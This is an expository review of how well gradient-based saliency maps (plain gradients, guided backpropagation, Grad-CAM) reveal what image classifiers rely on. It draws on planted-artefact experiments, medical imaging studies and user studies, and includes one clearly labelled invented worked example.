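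The scores are weaker evidence than the pictures. VarGrad scores either very badly or almost perfectly, depending on the mask. DeconvNet scores as well as the plain gradient, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it responds almost uniformly across a photograph, and a map that covers the whole image also covers the background.

It is especially easy to score well against the weighted mask. An edge detector marks the same edges in the bamboo whether or not a dog is in front of it, so its output would match the mask everywhere except on and around the animal. If the animal fills a fifth of the picture, the detector could score about 0.8 without using the network. Maps from a network trained on ordinary backgrounds would have been a better baseline than noise.

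Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on these images and found that it could reach high accuracy from the background alone or the animal alone. A network that can use the background may still use the animal too, so a map that marks both may be right. Even with the animal cut out, the background can reveal it, because a dog-shaped hole in a bamboo forest shows that there was a dog. They make the same point about BAM, where cutting out an object also leaves its outline behind.

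Maps are less useful for defects that have no location. Adebayo and colleagues also flipped 10% of the training labels in the task with birds and dogs. For each mislabelled image, they compared the map from the network trained on these labels with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 across all methods. As with the randomly labelled digits, both maps may be right, because a network can use the same wing for either label.

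### Labels decided by a coin toss

Zhou and colleagues forced a network to use a planted feature by making everything else uninformative. They collected 1,200 photographs for each of several bird species and chose pairs of species that networks easily confuse. Then they reassigned the two labels at random and added an artefact, such as a watermark, only to the images whose new label was positive. The bird no longer carries any information about the label, so a network that ignores the artefact can't do better than 50% accuracy on average.

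A network could still get a high score by luck, but the chance of this is easy to calculate. If the expected accuracy without the artefact is at most $p^*$, the probability of getting at least $m$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=m}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For $p^* = 0.5$, the probability of at least 190 correct answers out of 200 is less than $10^{-43}$. High accuracy therefore practically proves that the network uses the artefact, whereas the examples with the sky and the bamboo could not provide such proof.

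They used five artefacts: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels. For each map with values $s_i$, they computed the share that falls into the region $R$ where the artefact can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The region scored as correct has to include every place where an artefact could appear, even if the image has none there. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image because the top has no watermark, so a map that marks the empty top edge is correct. If only the visible watermark counted, this map would be scored as wrong.

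Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all of a map should fall inside the decisive regions. None of the five methods tested, which included the plain gradient but not guided backpropagation, did this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP that averages gradients between the image and other images. On average, 69% of its map fell in regions that covered 40% of the image, so pixels inside them were about 3.3 times as strong on average as pixels outside.

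The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If a network answers "negative" whenever it detects no watermark, a negative image contains little for a map to mark. When Zhou and colleagues followed the networks through training, the plain gradient's share rose only slightly or noisily, if at all, as accuracy improved, although the more accurate networks must have relied more on the artefact.

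In another experiment, they let the bird keep some of its value as evidence. A label kept its original meaning with probability $r$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. To decide what share the artefact should then receive, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. It averages what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For a network with perfect accuracy, the artefact adds $1 - 0.5$ when it comes first. When it comes second, it adds at least $1 - r$, because the bird alone gives an accuracy of at most $r$. After scaling the two shares to add up to 1, this gives

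$$\text{share of the artefact} \geq 1.5 - r$$

The share should be 1 when the labels are random and at least 0.7 when $r$ is 0.8. The plain gradient's share followed this range for watermarks, though only in images that had one, and did not follow it for the other artefacts.

A share of 1 is a demanding standard for a derivative. For example, a score might be 10 times a watermark feature, which is either 0 or 1, plus the sum of 100 other pixels with values between 0 and 1, each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1. Together, those pixels usually move the score by only about 0.3, so the watermark decides nearly every case. But the absolute values of their derivatives add up to 10, the same as the watermark's, so the watermark's share is only 50%. Every derivative is correct, but someone who reads the map as an account of the decision would overestimate the other pixels' influence.

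Planted artefacts are simpler than most of what a network learns from real photographs, and a network trained on randomly assigned labels may not resemble one that recognises birds. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic settings, concedes that they may look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before anyone relies on those methods. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that, before explaining a real network, developers should train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it.

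### Signals that nobody has pointed out

In all of these tests, the experimenter knows where to look, but someone inspecting a real network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this second case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, with X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a signal to the training images of one class only: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

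To check that the networks had learned the signal, the researchers added it to test images that a network had assigned to another class. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class. This test shows that the signal can change a network's answer, which is stronger than showing that the network does well on the signal alone.

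The map can then give the inspector a true warning, a false alarm or no warning. The table gives the average SSIM for the tag, first for the plain gradient and then for guided backpropagation:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.88 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.81 |
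| Both networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
| Both networks' maps of an image without a tag | 0.37 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.42 / 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation matched the tag best among the four map methods tested. Adebayo and colleagues note that this contradicts its poor reputation, but that the method is also more prone to false alarms. Its map matches the tag fairly well even when the network doesn't use the tag. One would expect this from a method that highlights whatever the filters respond to, because a tag consists of high-contrast letters.

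The difference between the top two rows matters more than either row alone because it shows how much the map's match with the tag depends on whether the network uses the tag. For guided backpropagation, the difference is 0.20 for hands, 0.13 for knees and 0.07 for dogs. For the plain gradient, it is 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05. On this reading, the guided map distinguishes the two networks slightly better, but neither map does so well enough for someone who sees only one network to tell whether it uses the tag.

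The absolute values are also hard to interpret because SSIM gives two completely black patches a score of 1. A tag covers only a small part of an X-ray, so a blank map would match the mask almost everywhere. Guided maps have more empty areas than plain gradient maps, which may explain part of their advantage.

For images without a tag, the inspector has nothing to notice if the two networks' maps are very similar. The guided maps were quite similar, at 0.64 to 0.75. The plain gradient's values were lower, but as in the weight tests, this may only reflect the noise in its maps rather than give a useful warning.

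The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. The similarity with the correct mask was only 0.13 to 0.29 for the plain gradient and 0.13 to 0.35 for guided backpropagation. A plausible reason for the low similarity with guided backpropagation is that blurring removes edges, so a network that recognises blur responds partly to missing edges, which a map of edges can't show.

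But the score may contribute here too, because a blurred background is much larger than a tag and a sparse map can't fill it. Another table in the appendix also gives different figures for the hand X-rays, 0.70 and 0.92, in what appears to be the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a suspected visible signal when computed for images that contain it and for the class associated with it, but that they are a poor way to discover a signal nobody suspects. In an experiment with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad maps, which average plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not clearly reject the spurious network even when they knew what signals to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to measure whether any type of explanation can reveal an unknown signal, and argues that some types may be effective.

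### Gradient on a block without information

False alarms also occur without conspicuous objects such as tags. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that a plain gradient map can highlight a region simply because the decisive part of other images is there.

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class. Because the square doesn't help identify the class, a good map should leave it blank.

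Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a fully connected network on these images. In their examples, the plain gradient maps of both networks highlight the square as well as the digit. If the digit is at the bottom of an image, the map also highlights the top, because the digit is at the top in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and prove that it happens in a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width.

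A network with two inputs shows how leakage can arise. Suppose each image contains, in random order, an informative value (1 for one class and −1 for the other) and an uninformative value (always 0). The score $S = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every image correctly. For the image (1, 0), the second input contributes nothing to the score, but the gradient is (1, 1) because changing either input would change the score. The gradient is the same for every image, so it can't show which input was decisive in a particular one. Leakage arises here because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it.

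Adversarially robust training removed the leakage. Ordinary training minimises the loss $L$ on the images as they are. Robust training minimises the loss after an adversary has changed each image in the most damaging way within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the label and $\delta$ for the change. Shah and colleagues used a distance of 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the fully connected network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white, or to change many pixels slightly. In their examples, the gradient maps of the robust networks mark only the digit.

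The two-input example suggests a reason. A second network could ignore any input between −0.2 and 0.2 and scale the rest so that (1, 0) still scores 1. Its gradient for this image is (1.25, 0), which correctly leaves out the uninformative input. An adversary that can move the input a distance of 0.2 can lower the first network's score from 1 to 0.72 by changing both inputs, but the second network's only to 0.75, because small changes to the uninformative input have no effect. With nine inputs, only one of them informative, the scores would fall to 0.40 and 0.75. Robust training therefore favours networks that don't react to small changes to uninformative inputs. Real networks are more complicated, but earlier work that Shah and colleagues cite also suggests that robust training suppresses irrelevant features.

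They tested real images too, where nobody knows the decisive pixels. For each image, they kept the fraction $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients and blacked out the rest, then trained a new network on the results. They did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients and subtracted the two accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

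This score is positive if large gradients mark the useful pixels, and zero on average for a random ranking. It was positive at every level below 100% for fully connected networks trained normally on photographs of house numbers. For other normally trained networks, the assumption failed badly in some cases, but it held fairly consistently for robust networks. The test is less direct evidence about the original network than BlockMNIST because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, including from their arrangement.

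These findings can be reconciled with BAM, where the plain gradient gave less weight to an irrelevant object than to the scene behind it. BAM only requires the object to receive less weight than the scene, so a map can pass even with a good deal of leakage onto the object. The object in BAM also never helps the scene network, wherever it lies, so training should favor filters that don't respond to it.

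Robust training produces a different network, so the clearer map doesn't explain the original one. Shah and colleagues didn't run these tests on guided backpropagation, so it is unknown whether robust training would help there too.

### Brightness instead of edges

Edges are often useful evidence, so a map that always draws edges will often look right. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, studied a case where edges are not useful evidence. They generated 128 by 128 pixel images, each with a single grey circle on a black background and 50 to 70 small squares as noise. The class depends only on the circle's brightness. Circles with values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 or 210 to 240 belong to one class and the ranges in between belong to two others, so a network can't solve the task by separating dark from bright.

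They trained two networks with four convolutional layers each on 250,000 images. The larger one reached 98.2% accuracy and the smaller one 91.7%, against a base rate of 35.3%. They also trained both on images with scrambled pixels, which destroys the circle's shape but keeps the brightness values. The larger network then reached 97.6% and the smaller one 84.5%. Brightness alone is therefore nearly enough for the larger network, while the smaller one benefits more from shape.

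Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy first tried ordinary guided backpropagation. They considered it unsuitable because such maps tend to emphasise edges whether or not the edges matter, and they wanted to show that their network uses pixels far from any edge. They therefore changed the method to measure the effect of patches instead of single pixels. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data, gave them a list of typical patches $p$. For each position, they added a small amount $\alpha$ of such a patch to the image $I$ and took the derivative of the output $f$:

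$$\left.\frac{\partial f(I + \alpha p)}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha = 0} = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial I_i}$$

The equation holds for the plain derivative. Their version also removes paths with negative derivatives, as guided backpropagation does, and keeps the largest result over several patches and sizes.

Measuring patches can reveal a weak but consistent effect. Suppose each of nine neighbouring pixels has a derivative of 0.1. A uniform patch with nine values of 1/3 gives 0.3, three times the derivative at any single pixel. Derivatives with mixed signs mostly cancel. In the examples that Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy show, the new map fills the inside of the circle.

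This is a reasonable demonstration that the form of a map depends on the method as well as the network. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the inside of the circle. The examples are selected and come with no score, and the method's designers built it to show something they already believed.

Because the background is black, the change in brightness at the circle's edge equals the circle's brightness. Apart from the noise, a network could therefore also determine the brightness from the edge alone, and a map showing only the edge would then be correct.

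The scrambled images don't rule this out, because the networks that classify them had to learn a different solution. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy also plotted the average response of individual channels and found that many respond to a particular range of brightness, but a channel that measures the height of the edge could do the same. A better test would use circles whose brightness changes gradually from the edge to the centre, so that the edge indicates one class and the middle another. The network's answers would show which part it relies on, and one could check whether each kind of map highlights that part.

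## How the maps are read in practice, and where readers go wrong

People who use saliency maps on real networks rarely know which part of an image decided the answer, so they infer it from the map. If the map highlights the object, they conclude that the network recognised the object. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* makes this inference explicitly about microscope images of lung tissue. Its heatmaps concentrate on tumour cells, which it describes as "convergent, human-auditable evidence that the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures". The paper uses Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, but people read plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps in the same way.

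The inference assumes that the map is strong on the tumour because the decision depends on those pixels. If the map would have been strong there anyway, it doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

### A dog on snow, with invented numbers

Suppose a network assigns "husky" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a husky on snow, and someone wants to know whether it recognised the dog. The dog covers 40% of the picture. The numbers in this example are invented.

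| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the "husky" map on the dog | 80% |
| Share of the map for another class, "teapot" | 79% |
| Share after scrambling the weights | 72% |
| Share for an edge filter | 75% |
| Probability of "husky", original photograph | 0.9 |
| Probability of "husky", snow replaced with dark rock | 0.2 |

The map for "husky" puts 80% of its strength on the dog, compared with 40% for an evenly spread map, but the map for "teapot" puts nearly as much there. The choice of "husky" therefore has almost nothing to do with why the map lies on the dog, though the map may still show where the network's filters respond. Comparing with "wolf" would be less informative, because the evidence for both classes may well be on the animal. The share hides changes within the dog, such as a shift from the ears to the tail, so one should also compare the two maps pixel by pixel.

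Scrambling the weights shows how much of the 80% share depends on training. Here, the scrambled network, which has learned nothing, reaches 72%. The test is worth repeating because each scrambling is only one random draw. If ten scrambled networks gave shares between 65% and 82%, the trained network's 80% would be unremarkable.

The edge filter doesn't use a network. It reaches 75% because fur has many more sharp transitions than smooth snow, so the photograph itself probably explains the map's high share. The map could still be correct, since a network that recognises huskies by their fur could produce the same map.

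One can express how little evidence remains as a ratio. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the network relies mainly on the dog, $B$ that it relies mainly on the background, and $M$ the observation that the map lies on the dog:

$$\frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(B \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M \mid B)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose 95% of networks that rely on the dog would give such a map, but so would 90% of those that rely on the background. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, so a reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability that the network relies on the dog at 51%. Planted-evidence tests are useful because they let researchers estimate these two percentages.

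Replacing the snow lowers the probability to 0.2, so the snow seems to matter a great deal, although only a fifth of the map lies on it. Both can be true. Suppose "wolf" is the only serious rival, and the map is the plain gradient of the "husky" score minus the "wolf" score. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The snow has 30,000 pixels, each with a derivative of 0.00012. The dog has 20,000 pixels, half with a derivative of 0.00072 and half with −0.00072. The absolute values add up to 3.6 on the snow and 14.4 on the dog, so 80% of the map lies on the dog.

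If the derivatives stay the same throughout, darkening all the snow from 1 to 0 lowers the difference by 3.6, from 2.2 to −1.4. The probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.4}} \approx 0.20$$

Darkening every pixel of the dog by the same amount would not change the output, because the positive and negative derivatives across the dog cancel. Each snow pixel has a weak effect, but these effects all have the same sign.

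Replacing pixels can mislead too, because the new picture may be unlike any of the training images. The pasted dog may have a hard outline, the wrong lighting or paws that don't touch the ground, and any of these could lower the probability even if the network never used the snow. A good check is to paste the same dog onto a different photograph of snow. This requires the same editing, so if the probability stays near 0.9, the editing probably didn't cause the earlier drop. Trying several other backgrounds also helps, in case dark rock is evidence for "wolf".

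It also helps to show the network the snow without the dog, because the drop to 0.2 doesn't establish whether the snow is enough on its own. If "husky" still gets 0.85, the snow is enough. If it gets 0.05, the high score requires both the snow and the dog.

Many tests of saliency methods alter pixels, usually in the order in which a map ranks them. Such tests rank the methods inconsistently, according to Tomsett and colleagues, whom Adebayo and colleagues cite in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Retraining the network on the altered images puts them in its training data, but the test then involves a different network.

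### A textbook and a heart disorder

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a pixel with a large derivative as one the network is "looking at". Birchfield had an AI model distil the book from online course notes, so the phrase is probably typical of how people talk about these maps. The phrase is loose because a derivative measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it.

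In the same chapter, Birchfield tests whether the maps track what a network uses. He trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile image. Its accuracy was 98% on test images with the square and 63% on test images without it. On the test images with the square, the highest point of the plain gradient map fell on the square 96% of the time. This never happened for a network trained without the square. A random point would land there about 2% of the time, so the map responded to the shortcut, and the second network is a suitable control.

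On clean images, the peak still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time, and Grad-CAM's peak did 92% of the time. Birchfield takes this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more, since it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. The response to the empty corner may be correct, because a missing marker can also be evidence, as with the watermarks of Zhou and colleagues. "Looking at" is still an odd way to describe that response. Birchfield advises readers to interpret the maps with some scepticism.

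In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) used guided backpropagation to study a network that locates the cause of a heart disorder. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra pathway carries electrical signals from the atria to the ventricles. Doctors can destroy the pathway with a catheter, and knowing where it is beforehand helps. The team trained networks to place it in one of 24 regions of the heart, using 8,842 electrocardiograms simulated from a model of one person's heart. The network whose maps they studied was right for 95% of the test recordings. It treats each recording as a picture, with 200 time steps along one side and the 12 leads, or standard recording channels, along the other.

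Ragonesi and colleagues computed three kinds of map for correctly classified recordings: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the other two. The expert who had generated the data inspected the maps. All three kinds marked the QRS complex, the large deflection produced as the ventricles activate, and the delta wave, a slurred start to the QRS complex that is typical of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. They conclude that the network relies on physiologically meaningful signals.

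The researchers had cut each recording down to the 200 milliseconds around the QRS complex, so there was little else for the maps to mark. A network with scrambled weights might also have produced maps that mark the complex, and so might a simple measure of the curve's steepness, which is the equivalent of an edge filter here.

Their index of lead importance is more informative. It adds up the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM maps $M$ for each lead $l$, over all time steps $t$ and all correctly classified recordings $x$ of a class, and divides by the total for all leads:

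$$LI_l = \frac{\sum_x \sum_t |M_{tl}(x)|}{\sum_{k} \sum_x \sum_t |M_{tk}(x)|}$$

Lead V2 ranked highest for both ventricles. Gillette and colleagues had earlier found that the same lead varied most with the position of the pathway. Ragonesi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the network reflects real conduction in the heart "rather than spurious correlations". They add that V2 may rank so high partly because of the heart orientation and electrode positions of the one simulated person.

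The agreement is a real check, but both studies used the same simulated recordings, and the lead that varies most may also have the largest and steepest waves. A map that favours steep waves would then rank V2 highly for any network. The body of the paper reports no maps for a different region or for scrambled weights, and no test with a lead missing.

Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation doesn't inherently focus on a class. Multiplying by Grad-CAM partly addresses this, because the balance between leads can then depend on the class. If the guided map has values of 8 and 6 in two leads, Grad-CAM weights of 1 and 0.5 for one class give 8 and 3, while weights of 0.5 and 1 for another give 4 and 6. But Grad-CAM responded broadly across many leads in this study, so much of the balance still depends on the guided map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and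 colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change when they scrambled the network's weights.

The heart maps may still be right, since these results came from photographs and small pictures and may not carry over to electrocardiograms. A more direct test would be to replace one lead at a time with its average curve and measure how much accuracy falls. If replacing V2 caused the largest drop, that would support the ranking without relying on any map.

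### Comparing maps with radiologists

Brima and Atemkeng (2024) observe in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* that much of the medical research on such maps relies on visual inspection instead of statistical analysis. Researchers who do take measurements often measure agreement with an expert. *HybridCATNet*, a study of pneumonia detection, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps of 300 chest X-rays with radiologists' annotations. In 92.7% of cases, the heatmap covered more than 70% of the infected area. The average IoU was 0.81, and clinicians rated the explanations 4.6 out of 5 for coherence.

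Other evaluations found much less agreement. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma study, summarises two broader comparisons on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest) and concluded that saliency maps need additional scrutiny in such a high-risk field. Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods on several networks. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

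These are good reasons not to use such maps to find a lesion. They are weaker evidence that the maps fail to explain the network, since a correct map would also miss the lesion if the network relied on something else, such as a hospital tag. To test what the network relies on, one has to change the lesion or the tag and see how the output changes.

Medical classifiers often have only one output, such as a score $S$ for pneumonia, which makes it harder to compare classes. The score for "no pneumonia" is then $-S$, so the two plain gradient maps have identical absolute values, as with "elephant" and "non-elephant" in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. For these classifiers, scrambling the weights or altering the image is a more useful control.

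### Whether people notice a faulty network

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes a study of how people use maps to judge a network. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For four dog breeds at a time, they saw the photographs, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

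Participants judged a sound network, one with a scrambled last layer, one trained on random labels, and the sound network again on photographs of breeds it had never seen. They rejected the network in all three faulty conditions, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong and seldom because of the maps.

The remaining network had learned to rely on backgrounds. In its training images, every beagle stood in front of a canyon, every pug in front of a highway, and so on for ten breeds. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its predictions should mostly have been right, and the maps were the main clue that something was wrong. The average ratings were:

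| Map | Sound network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective networks from the maps. The plain gradient results are a little more encouraging, since the faulty network scored 1.5 points lower than the sound one. Some of that gap may not be due to the maps, because dogs pasted in front of canyons look odd and no group saw the predictions without maps. But ratings of the same faulty network differed by about a point between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so the maps probably did influence people. Even so, the faulty network's average rating of 2.35 is not a clear rejection, and some participants recommended it.

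Most participants said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. They were making the usual inference in reverse, which worked reasonably well because the plain gradient can move to the background when a network relies on the background. The study left out guided backpropagation because Adebayo and colleagues chose from methods that had done better in their tests with scrambled weights. A map that stayed on the dog would presumably have reassured participants about the faulty network.

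Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they knew the breeds. Most people can see that a pug isn't a beagle, but they can't check a diagnosis from an X-ray, so they might rely more on the map when judging a diagnosis. The paper also cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a network but gave them limited help in predicting its outputs for new images.

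A network can produce a sensible-looking map for a kind of image it was never trained on. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps of Fashion-MNIST clothes with a network trained on these images and with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs. The two networks' guided backpropagation maps had an average SSIM of 0.80, although the rank correlation of their pixels was only 0.25. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was 0.57 and the rank correlation was about zero. The images' blank backgrounds may account for some of the similarity, but a person who judges by appearance could easily mistake the VGG-16 map for a good explanation.

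### Uses that don't require an explanation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues propose testing which changes leave a method's maps unaffected and rejecting the method for any task that depends on those changes. If a map stayed the same when the model was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The method could still be used for tasks that don't depend on the class or even on training.

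When a photograph has one main object, these maps can be used to segment it roughly, even though they would mark the same place for every class. The result can be checked directly against hand-drawn outlines. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning*, Dubost and colleagues used plain gradient maps to segment structures in brain scans with only weak supervision. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system that uses guided backpropagation as one step in detecting shadows in ultrasound images. Users of such a system need it to locate the shadow correctly, whatever the reason the map marks that place.

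Guided backpropagation can also show which details of an image survive the ReLU masks of the forward pass. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass at different layers to find where VGG-16 loses colour and background. Researchers can learn something from such maps about what the layers represent, whether or not the decision depends on it. A detail missing from a single map isn't necessarily lost in the forward pass, because the backward ReLU also deletes details that reach the chosen unit only through negative signals. Starting from several units in the same layer reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that a detail is lost.

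Readers can also use a map to choose which pixels to test. The survey describes a method for grading diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. It computes a saliency map, paints over the most prominent areas with plausible surroundings, and repeats this until the network's classification changes or the process reaches a limit. The repeated maps also brought out less obvious areas and had higher sensitivity than ordinary saliency maps. The painted images may be unlike those the network was trained on, so a changed classification needs the same checks as the husky on dark rock.
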